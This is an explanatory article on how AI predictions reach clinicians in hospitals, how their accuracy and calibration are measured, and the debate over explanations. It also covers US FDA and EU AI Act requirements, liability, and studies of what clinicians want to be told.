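# What clinicians need to understand about AI predictions, and how tracing errors improves medical AI

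## How AI predictions reach clinicians and how they go wrong

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate what is not yet known about a patient, such as whether someone on a ward will need intensive care by tomorrow or whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer. The programs that deliver these estimates are a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. The clinician decides whether to act on the estimate and is responsible for the result either way.

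In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) used a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals to estimate that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their health. About 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Generative AI, which produces new text, had reached 77% of hospitals, more than double the share a year earlier.

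### From patient record to bedside decision

In 2021 Stanford Hospital in California introduced an alert for clinical deterioration, the worsening of a patient already in hospital. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, described its working parts. The path starts in the electronic health record, where staff and laboratories enter their measurements. Every 15 minutes a program takes the latest values of 31 measures for each inpatient and feeds them to a model, a mathematical formula that turns the inputs into a risk score. Epic Systems, the company that supplies the hospital's record software, built the model. It is a logistic regression, which in its basic form multiplies each measurement x by a weight w and adds up the results:

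z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₁x₃₁

It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When a measurement with a large positive weight rises, the probability rises too. Epic's model expresses the risk as a score from 0 to 100.

The weights come from training data, a collection of past cases. Each case pairs a patient's measurements with a label, the recorded answer that the model should predict. A computer adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. For Epic's model, the label is whether the patient went on to a rapid response call (a summons to the hospital's emergency team), a transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU), a cardiac arrest or death. Labels like these are an imperfect stand-in for illness because some ICU transfers are planned. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey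 and colleagues (2025) built a rival deterioration model from the records of 901,491 admissions, but they could not separate expected transfers from unexpected ones.

The model's score triggers an alert only when it reaches a threshold, which Stanford set at 65 after testing the model on 6,232 hospital stays. The testers counted only rapid response calls and unplanned ICU transfers that came 6 to 18 hours after the prediction. Epic's own testing had not included this delay, but the Stanford clinicians saw little use in a warning that came too late to act on.

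The alert reaches staff as a flag beside the patient's name, a banner across the top of the chart, and, when the patient's score first crosses the threshold, a message to a mobile phone. None of these shows the score, because the model was only moderately good at ranking patients and the designers did not want anyone to assume that a patient at 90 was sicker than a patient at 70. Staff instead read that flagged patients have a 1 in 5 chance of needing a rapid response call or ICU transfer within the next 6 to 18 hours.

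The clinician who receives the alert first judges whether it is accurate and relevant, then gathers the team for a short meeting with a checklist. They agree on the likely reason for the deterioration, check vital signs, oxygen needs and intravenous access, decide on changes to care, and plan what to do if the patient gets worse. The banner covers the meaning of "high risk", the model's accuracy and the recommended next steps. Holdsworth and colleagues don't mention it giving a reason why this particular patient crossed the threshold, so the team has to work that out as the first item on the checklist.

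In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the arrangement helped by comparing patients whose highest score fell within 7 points of the threshold on either side. These patients should differ little except that one group set off the alert. At the threshold, the combined rate of rapid response calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert, though the uncertainty is wide (0.8 to 20.1 points). Deaths did not change significantly. The study tested the model, alert and team meeting together, so it doesn't show how much the prediction itself contributed.

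CHARTwatch, a separate system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, sends its predictions in more ways. It pages physicians about high-risk patients, sends charge nurses a twice-daily list that helps them match experienced nurses to the sickest patients, and emails the palliative care team daily. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in that risk. There too, the predictions were introduced along with changes to how staff worked.

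### Image classifiers and language models

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a scan, whereas the Stanford model takes in named measurements such as pulse. The classifier is usually a neural network, a formula with a very large number of weights arranged in layers, and no single weight corresponds to anything a radiologist would recognise. Its training labels may come from biopsies or radiologists' earlier readings. In breast screening, it typically gives the examination a risk score and marks suspicious areas. The score can also determine how many radiologists read the examination. In the MASAI trial, summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores.

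An AI tool's score and the mark it places on an image can be wrong independently of each other. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed the screening images of 46 women whose cancers were found only after a negative result. The software marked the true site of the cancer in 16 of them. In another 11, it gave a raised score but marked the wrong place. A radiologist who checked only the marked spot in those 11 might reasonably have dismissed a justified warning.

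A large language model is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word fragment, and it outputs text. Richwine and colleagues report that 73% of US hospitals use generative AI to draft notes from recorded consultations, 34% to write discharge summaries and 33% to summarise charts for nursing handovers. When such a model suggests a diagnosis, it usually gives no score or threshold, so the clinician has to judge the sentences themselves. A single answer may contain both correct and incorrect sentences, and asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

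### Measuring how often predictions are right

The Stanford test shows how the basic measures work. Holdsworth and colleagues reported the number of stays, the number of events and two rates, which together give the approximate counts below.

| | Event followed | No event followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 122 | 152 |
| No alert | 122 | 5,958 | 6,080 |
| Total | 152 | 6,080 | 6,232 |

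Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 30 of 152, or 20%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, here 5,958 of 6,080, or 98%. A clinician responding to an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are followed by an event. Here that is 30 of 152 alerts, the "1 in 5" on the banner. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when events are rare. This model was right in 96% of stays, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right in almost 98%.

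Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected results for the same Epic model from other hospitals. In the Yale New Haven system, a threshold of 41 caught half of the patients who deteriorated, but only 6% of alerts were correct. At a threshold of 54, 14% of alerts were correct, but the model caught only 24% of those patients. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed patient suffers and how many false alarms a ward will tolerate. According to *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022), the CHARTwatch developers asked clinicians, who would accept about two false alerts for each true one. In use, the ratio was closer to three.

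Researchers often compare models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Stanford measured 0.70 for the Epic model. Patel and colleagues found an average of 0.79 across seven studies, but individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a result from one hospital is weak evidence of how well the model will perform at another.

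A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate risks. It is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second formula overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and the second 206. A model can also be poorly calibrated over only part of its range. When Churpek and colleagues ran their model on live hospital data, predicted and actual rates agreed closely at low scores, but at high scores more patients deteriorated than the model predicted.

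### Kinds of explanation

None of these measures gives a reason for an output. An explanation is information offered as the reason a model gave a particular output. People also use the word for a description of the whole model, which doesn't give the reason for a particular output. Churpek and colleagues listed the inputs that mattered most to their model across all patients. The highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours came first, followed by the amount of oxygen the patient was receiving. A nurse cannot tell from that list why a particular patient has a high score today, because that patient's breathing may be normal and the score may come from falling blood pressure. Churpek and colleagues wrote that clinicians still need to know which variables drive an individual patient's risk.

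Some models are designed to be easy to interpret. Clinicians can calculate the Modified Early Warning Score, an older deterioration score, by hand, adding points for each abnormal vital sign, so they can see which signs raised the total. A logistic regression is nearly as easy to interpret for anyone who has its weights, but clinicians often do not have them. For example, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* noted in 2021 that Epic had not made public its deterioration model's structure or parameters.

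The model that Churpek and colleagues built combines many small decision trees, and nobody can follow the whole calculation by eye. Neural networks are even harder to follow. Developers explain models like these by running a second method on the finished model. This may produce a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output, or a saliency map, which shows such scores in colour over an image. These explanations can be wrong about the model. A faithful explanation describes what drove the output, even if it sounds implausible, but a reader can judge only plausibility at a glance. When a language model writes out reasons for its own answer, those can be wrong too, because they are also generated text.

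Using a more readable model reduces accuracy in some cases but not others. The tree-based model reached an AUROC of 0.834, well above the hand-calculated score's 0.704, though it also used 97 inputs. In Toronto, Pou-Prom and colleagues tried several methods, including neural networks, and chose a simpler regression-based model because it performed about as well.

### Where errors enter

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithmic error as any wrong output, or a correct output produced by a flawed process. Either kind of error can start at any of six points between the record and the decision.

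- The input: a value is wrong, late or missing, like the body temperature of 6,932 °C that Pou-Prom and colleagues found in the Toronto records.
- The training data or labels: the past cases include too few patients of some kind, or the recorded answers are themselves mistaken.
- A spurious correlation: the model relies on a pattern with no dependable link to the disease, such as the ink that surgeons draw on skin around a suspected cancer.
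- Dataset shift: the data in use differ from the data behind the model, as when the Toronto hospital changed its troponin test (a blood test for heart damage) while CHARTwatch was still on trial.
- The threshold: a reasonable score falls on the wrong side of a badly placed line.
- The use of the output: a clinician follows wrong advice (overreliance) or rejects right advice (underreliance).

A false alert looks the same on the screen whichever of these caused it, but the cause affects who can act on it. Liu and colleagues point out that hospital staff usually cannot change the model, but can correct its inputs and control the circumstances in which colleagues use it. A fault in the training data has to go back to the developer.

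### Two uses of explanation

A clinician with a few minutes for one patient wants an explanation that helps them decide whether to act on the AI's prediction. The team responsible for the system has more time and many predictions to examine, and wants explanations that show what causes the wrong ones and how to prevent them.

Suppose an attribution shows that a respiratory rate of 61 accounts for most of a patient's risk score. The nurse counts the patient's breaths, gets 16, and corrects the typing error. The attribution also gives the technical team a reason to search for other alerts based on impossible values, and perhaps to limit what the software accepts, as the CHARTwatch developers did by cutting off extreme values before they reached the model.

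In the skin-cancer example, a saliency map helps developers more than it helps the dermatologist. If the map highlights the surgeon's ink, developers have a strong clue about what went wrong, and they can test the model on images without ink and then change the training data. The dermatologist learns only that this output deserves little trust, and still has to diagnose the patient.

Explanations for clinicians and explanations for repairing the model therefore need separate tests. An explanation works at the bedside if it helps clinicians follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. It works for repair if it identifies the real cause of the errors, so that fixing that cause stops them. An analysis that takes an engineer two days to read could be good for repair but useless on a ward round.

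## Deciding what a clinician must understand before acting

How much a clinician needs to understand about a prediction depends on what they have to do with it. The argument for explanations is based on four tasks the clinician must still perform after the software makes a prediction.

### The case for understanding

The clinician first has to judge whether the prediction applies to this patient. A model's measured accuracy holds for patients like those in its tests. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans. A doctor may assume that it reads chest scans well in general, although it may fail on rarer diseases, unusual cases or scans from a different population. To avoid that mistake, the doctor needs to know which tasks the developer built and tested the model for.

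The second task is to add facts that the model lacked. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) describes an imagined case in which an algorithm analyses a young man's blood results and suggests that he is healthy. He goes home and dies of cardiac arrest six weeks later. The algorithm's inputs did not include his family history, which contained many early cardiac deaths. A doctor who knew that family history was missing could have asked about his relatives. A doctor who doesn't know the inputs can also count a fact twice, for example by raising a risk estimate because the patient smokes when the score already includes smoking.

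Third, the clinician has to justify the decision to patients and colleagues. Telling a woman that her score was 83 does little to explain why she needs a biopsy. Lack and colleagues note that some writers go further, holding that informed consent requires the patient to know the steps by which the AI reached its output. A more modest view is that the doctor must give the patient reasons for the decision, which can come from the examination, other tests and the tool's record.

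Finally, the clinician has to object when the output is wrong. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a case raised by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group. An AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check the data it used. Because the treatment seems sensible, nothing prompts the physician to question it.

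### Knowing the tool and knowing the reason

Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from treating all of this as one kind of understanding. Knowledge of the tool covers its purpose, its inputs, how often it errs and where it fails, and is the same for every patient. Knowledge of the reason means knowing what drove a single output. A simpler kind, between these two, is knowing which values the software used for a particular patient. The table shows how each can help.

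| Task | Knowledge of the tool | This patient's input values | The reason for this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the prediction applies | Which patients the developer tested it on | Missing or unusual values | Whether the score depends on something that is normal for this patient |
| Add missing facts | Which facts the model never uses | Which facts had not yet reached the record | How heavily a known fact already counts |
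| Justify the decision | Error rates and trial results | Findings that the patient can recognise | What the model responded to, if the explanation is faithful |
| Object to a wrong output | Known weaknesses | A mistyped or outdated value | Which value to check first |

The banner at Stanford Hospital, for example, gives staff knowledge of the tool but no reason for the individual alert.

Some errors can be caught without an explanation of the prediction. A nurse could spot a mistyped value in a plain list of inputs, for example. But few people would read a list of 97 inputs, so a feature attribution that put the suspect value at the top would save time.

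### Tested reliability and the comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors can use an AI tool without knowing the reasons for its outputs if good studies support it. Doctors already use drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Prescribing these drugs was justified because studies showed that they worked for certain patients in certain circumstances. Theories about mechanism are a weaker guide, since treatments with convincing theories have failed in tests. London concluded that AI should have to meet the same standard of evidence as drugs.

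Lack and colleagues accept this argument. They add that clinicians should know that an output can be wrong and, ideally, in which kinds of cases errors are more likely. They think this should be measured while the tool is in use, which doesn't require explaining individual outputs. London's position still requires a good deal of knowledge about the tool, because a study supports only the use it tested.

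An alert's average reliability doesn't show whether a particular patient is an exception. Imagine that 100 patients set off an alert and 20 of them deteriorate. Forty of the 100 have a lung disease that always keeps their breathing fast, and 2 of those 40 deteriorate. The other 18 who deteriorate are among the 60 without the disease. The 20% risk is correct for the whole group, but the risk is 5% for patients with the lung disease and 30% for the rest.

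A defender of London can answer that the developer should measure the alert's accuracy in lung patients and publish it. That works for common conditions, but no study will include enough patients with lung disease, a recent operation and a rare blood disorder to measure its accuracy for them. A faithful explanation could help with such a patient. If fast breathing accounts for most of the score and the nurse knows that this patient always breathes fast, the nurse has good reason to doubt the alert.

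Doctors face the same uncertainty with drugs, but they can often watch how the patient responds and change the dose. They learn less from acting on an alert, because if they treat the patient and the patient does not deteriorate, they can't be sure whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

In practice, most tools lack the evidence that London's argument calls for. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarised a review of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The review may have missed some trials, but the gap is too large for missed trials to explain most of it.

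A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, while the Epic deterioration model ranked patients well in some hospitals and poorly in others. One good trial therefore supports using a drug in more hospitals than it would a model. London's argument still sets a valid standard, but few current tools meet it, so it doesn't justify using most of them without explanations.

### Explanations that fail for the individual patient

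Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam accept that clinicians would benefit from knowing the reason for an output, but doubt that current methods can provide it. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they point out that a saliency map shows which parts of an image were important to the model's output, but not what the model found there. A coloured patch on a chest X-ray may cover lung tissue, the edge of the heart and an artery. The radiologist has to guess which of these mattered, and will tend to assume it was the one a radiologist would use, which can make a wrong prediction look well founded.

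The explanation method can also be wrong, and the reader has no way to tell when it is. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommended testing the model thoroughly as the main protection for patients. They still thought explanations could help developers and auditors, who can compare many cases and look for patterns that a single map would not reveal.

This objection is strongest for images. An attribution to respiratory rate is less ambiguous than a patch of colour on an image, and a nurse can check the rate in a minute. The attribution still doesn't show whether the model responded to the rate alone or to its combination with something else, such as the patient's age.

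In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Boris Babic and colleagues made a narrower objection, to explanations that come from a second, simpler model fitted to the original model's outputs. The second model can reproduce an output in a different way from the original, so clinicians feel they understand the prediction but gain little actual understanding. Two patients who are almost alike may also get similar predictions with quite different explanations. If the stated reason is not what produced the output, it is a poor basis for deciding who was at fault. Babic and colleagues concluded that regulators should concentrate on whether a tool is safe and effective, and should not generally require explanations of this kind.

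One answer is to test the explanation. If the explanation is that a patient's low oxygen level was the main reason for a high score, a technical team can raise the oxygen value, run the model again and see whether the score falls. Explanations that pass many such tests deserve more confidence than untested ones. Ward staff don't have time for this, so someone has to do the testing before they start using the tool. Even when the average result is good, some individual explanations will still be wrong.

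### Models that people can read

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a different conclusion from the same weakness in her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. She argued that if an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. But an explanation that matches only some of the time is wrong for some patients, and the clinician doesn't know which. She concluded that developers should build models that people can read from the start, so that a reader can see how much each fact counts, add what is missing and notice a typing error.

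Logistic regression shows what this offers. In its basic form, the difference between a patient's sum z and that of a reference patient divides exactly into one part for each measurement:

z − z_ref = w₁(x₁ − r₁) + w₂(x₂ − r₂) + …

Here r stands for the reference patient's values. Suppose the weight for respiratory rate is 0.1 and the patient takes 28 breaths a minute. Relative to an average inpatient, who takes 18, respiratory rate adds 1.0 to the sum. Relative to the same patient yesterday, who took 26, it adds only 0.2. Both figures describe the model accurately. The first explains why this patient scores higher than others, and the second explains why the score has risen since yesterday. Even with a readable model, the designer has to decide which explanation the clinician needs.

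Readable models can reveal errors that ordinary accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known example, in which a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real in those records because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. But if hospitals had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it would have endangered those patients. People could see the problem because the model expressed what it had learned as rules, whereas testing it on more records of the same kind would have confirmed the pattern. London's standard would also have caught the error if researchers had run a trial of sending patients home based on the model's predictions, but patients would have been harmed in the process.

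Rudin argues that readable models are often little or no less accurate than others when the inputs are meaningful measurements, contrary to the usual objection. The CHARTwatch developers' experience in Toronto supports her. The success of Churpek and colleagues' tree-based model doesn't refute her, because a fair test would give a readable model the same 97 inputs. Her argument is harder to apply to scans, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. A readable design also does little for clinicians if the company, like Epic, doesn't share the model's weights.

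### When a model writes out its reasoning

Language models have made the problem harder because they can produce a reason on request in fluent medical prose. Many now generate a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model uses as further input before giving its final answer. This tends to improve the answer. Lack and colleagues argue that readers take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer, although studies have found that it does not always match the actual process. Users often see something even further removed from that process, such as a summary by a smaller model or a label like "evaluating".

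Their account of how this misleads people has two parts. Text that reads like someone working through a problem encourages the reader to think of the software as a reasoner. This alone doesn't make the reader defer to it, since people often ignore other people's reasoning. But if the reader also believes the software knows more than they do, its answer may replace their own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. A doctor in this position may wrongly believe they understand the tool, and may stop looking at the patient-specific evidence.

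Lack and colleagues argue that even a faithful chain of thought would not be enough, because a reader may still accept a wrong answer after seeing an accurate account of how the model reached it. Clinical judgement also draws on several sources, so no generated text can be its only basis. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons and warning against the practice in training.

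This is a conceptual argument that relies on other people's experiments. The authors acknowledge that in one of those experiments, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. The recommendation also goes further than the argument requires, because a written reason may contain claims that a doctor can check. If it cites a potassium level of 6.1 and a particular guideline, the doctor can look up both, and what they find is useful however the model arrived at its answer. The doctor can then treat the text as an argument about the patient, which deserves as much weight as the facts the doctor confirms.

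### What US regulators ask developers to show

US device law has no general rule requiring AI predictions to come with reasons, but it does give developers an incentive to help clinicians understand their software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not legally a medical device, and so is exempt from the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information such as test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

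The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets these conditions. The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and what quality they must have;
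- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can see how well it may work for their own patients;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

Most of this is about the tool as a whole, but one of the FDA's examples comes close to requiring a reason for the individual output. In that example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It fails the last condition because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record, gives too little detail about the data and doesn't show the key variables that influenced the recommendation. The FDA expects adequate background information even when the software is complex or the method is a trade secret.

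Software that fails a condition is still allowed, but it counts as a device, which the FDA can regulate. Most of the tools relevant here fail at least one condition. Image readers fail the first. Alerts fail the last, because the FDA considers that a professional with a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Its examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration.

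For these tools, FDA oversight partly replaces the clinician's review. This is sensible for emergencies, but its value depends on the evidence the FDA requires. Judging by Shroff's figures, that evidence seldom includes the effect on patients.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency's discussion paper bases a device's risk on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools.

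### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act contains more direct duties, but those that matter most for medical devices do not apply yet. They concern high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output.

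Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A developer could satisfy much of this with good information about the tool, since neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a reason for every output.

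Under Article 86, someone whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer from a significant decision has the right to ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could answer by explaining how its staff used the output, without describing the model's internal workings. The right covers only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients. Software that reads mammograms is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so a woman whose scan it misread could not normally rely on Article 86.

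In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus delayed the EU AI Act's start dates. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the date for high-risk systems in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

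According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the delayed part, so patients probably cannot make much use of it before December 2027. The duties for medical devices may also change. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which covered the provisional agreement, described a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where product safety law already contains equivalent ones.

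### Liability and professional responsibility

When a patient claims negligence, a court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonable physician would have, which Lack and colleagues describe as using tools and evidence as a competent physician would. Doctors rely on blood tests without knowing the chemistry of the analyser, so the standard is unlikely to require them to know how a neural network calculates its output. A clinician would find it much harder to defend using a tool on patients for whom nobody had tested it, or following its advice when clear signs at the bedside contradicted it.

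Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine at Stanford, said in the talk reported by Stanford HAI that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't necessarily encourage developers to explain their models. A poor model that nobody can understand may attract fewer lawsuits than a better, understandable one, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. Keeping a person involved may also increase the liability of hospitals and clinicians, since the error may be connected to how that person used the output. Mello advised hospitals to record which version of a model they use and to consider telling patients about it. Patients who feel uninformed can add a consent claim to a malpractice claim.

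Contracts also affect who pays. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The AMA's 2026 liability framework responds to such arrangements. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

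The AMA's brief gives each of these groups its own duties. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarised the reasoning: physicians cannot be the patient's only protection because they have too little control over how companies build AI tools and how hospitals introduce them. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

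The shield's drawback is that a doctor who cannot be sued has less reason to check the output. The AMA's best answer is its example of hidden laboratory results, where the doctor has no way to check. That answer is weaker if the developer displays the inputs and their dates, as the FDA recommends. Under the proposal, physicians would still have to know which patients a tool is for, what information it needs and what it cannot do, so that they can use it as intended. A speaker quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* had asked for much the same knowledge in 2025, while maintaining that physicians are ultimately responsible for outcomes.

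The medical profession has not yet decided how much explanation to expect. Under a June 2026 policy, the AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validation, transparency and explainability in decision support.

Liability determines who pays after an injury, but hospitals also need to decide beforehand who looks after the tool. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and finds that organisations don't always make clear who must validate, monitor and correct a clinical AI system. A doctor who understands a prediction well enough to reject it can protect one patient, but the next patient may get the same wrong prediction unless someone is responsible for receiving and investigating the doctor's objection.

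## Finding out what clinicians need to be told

Researchers have tried to learn what clinicians want to know about a prediction mainly by interviewing them and, less often, by watching them use a tool.

### What intensive care and emergency clinicians asked for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed 10 clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each interview included an imagined case in which the software disagreed with the clinician. The intensive care clinicians were asked to imagine an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had caused no concern. The emergency clinicians were asked to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. The interviewers asked what the clinicians would do next and what information would help.

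The clinicians mainly wanted to be able to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They would accept a weak model if they knew why it fell short, for example because it didn't use part of the patient's history. Tonekaboni and colleagues sorted the clinicians' requests into classes of explanation.

The clinicians repeatedly asked for the important features, the facts about the patient that drove the prediction. They could compare these with their own judgement and decide what to check. But a feature can influence the prediction and still be useless to staff. There is little point in highlighting a patient's age, for instance, if staff would do the same for a patient of any age.

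Showing clinicians similar patients was less popular. Some wanted to know how colleagues had treated comparable cases and what happened next, which could help with a difficult diagnosis. But they did not want to read about other patients during an emergency. "Similar" is also hard to define, because two patients may reach the same outcome through very different illnesses.

They also wanted to know how uncertain each prediction was, because a model's overall accuracy was not enough information. Some suggested that the software report only highly certain predictions, which would reduce needless alarms. This is harder than it sounds because a predicted risk already expresses uncertainty. If the risk is 20%, a second figure would have to describe how wrong the 20% might be. The range might be 17% to 23% for a patient with complete records who resembles thousands of past patients, but 5% to 50%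 for someone with a rare disease and missing blood results.

Finally, intensive care clinicians wanted to see changes over time. A respiratory rate of 28 is more alarming in a patient who was at 16 this morning than in one who has been at 28 all week. A few also wanted models designed to follow ordinary clinical reasoning. One senior doctor asked for the equation's weights but added that too much detail would not help.

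The interviewers probably encouraged some of these answers by asking directly whether the top measurements behind a prediction would be useful, since few people turn down information that takes no effort to get. Most of the clinicians already knew about machine learning in medicine, so colleagues with less interest in it might have asked for something else.

### Comparing three kinds of explanation

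In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) gave 11 Dutch clinicians a simple made-up example with three explanations to compare: a feature attribution, a counterfactual (the smallest change to the patient's data that would change the model's answer), and a readable model made of short, weighted rules.

The clinicians tended to prefer the feature scores, which they could understand at a glance. But some doubted that a complex decision could be so simple, and one found it almost unbelievable. Two said they might prefer feature scores because they already knew them. That familiarity is unsurprising, because *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 82 user studies presented feature importance, and 36 of those presented nothing else.

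Counterfactuals took longer to understand. They also raised a question about causation, because even if a lower heart rate would reduce the predicted risk, slowing the heart with a drug might not make the patient safer. One clinician objected that a counterfactual draws attention away from the real patient to a hypothetical one. The rules felt closer to medical reasoning, but two clinicians thought a long set would be too complicated to use on the spot.

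About half of the clinicians brought up the model's background without being asked, including what data the developers had used and how they had tested it. This is better evidence of a real need than a "yes" to a direct question. One clinician said that a doctor can trust a device and still feel uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision that came from someone else's thinking, and more information may not solve that problem.

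### When explanations disagree

Two feature attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units to test how much this matters to clinicians. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicted, up to 8 hours ahead, when a patient would set off the hospital's existing early warning score. Each prediction came with two lists of three main factors, one from each method. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that later triggered the warning at the top of its list, and the other left it out. For the second patient, both listed the vital sign that triggered the warning but ranked it differently.

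The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. They would examine the patient anyway, and three said that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information taken out of context might make a clinician less certain.

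Disagreement between the lists may be more harmful than it looks here, because every prediction in these scenarios was correct. When a patient is deteriorating, the nurse goes to the right bed whichever list is shown. When the alert is false, the nurse needs a reason to doubt it, and a misleading list could make the alert more convincing. Even after a correct alert, a doctor could order different tests depending on whether the list starts with breathing or blood pressure.

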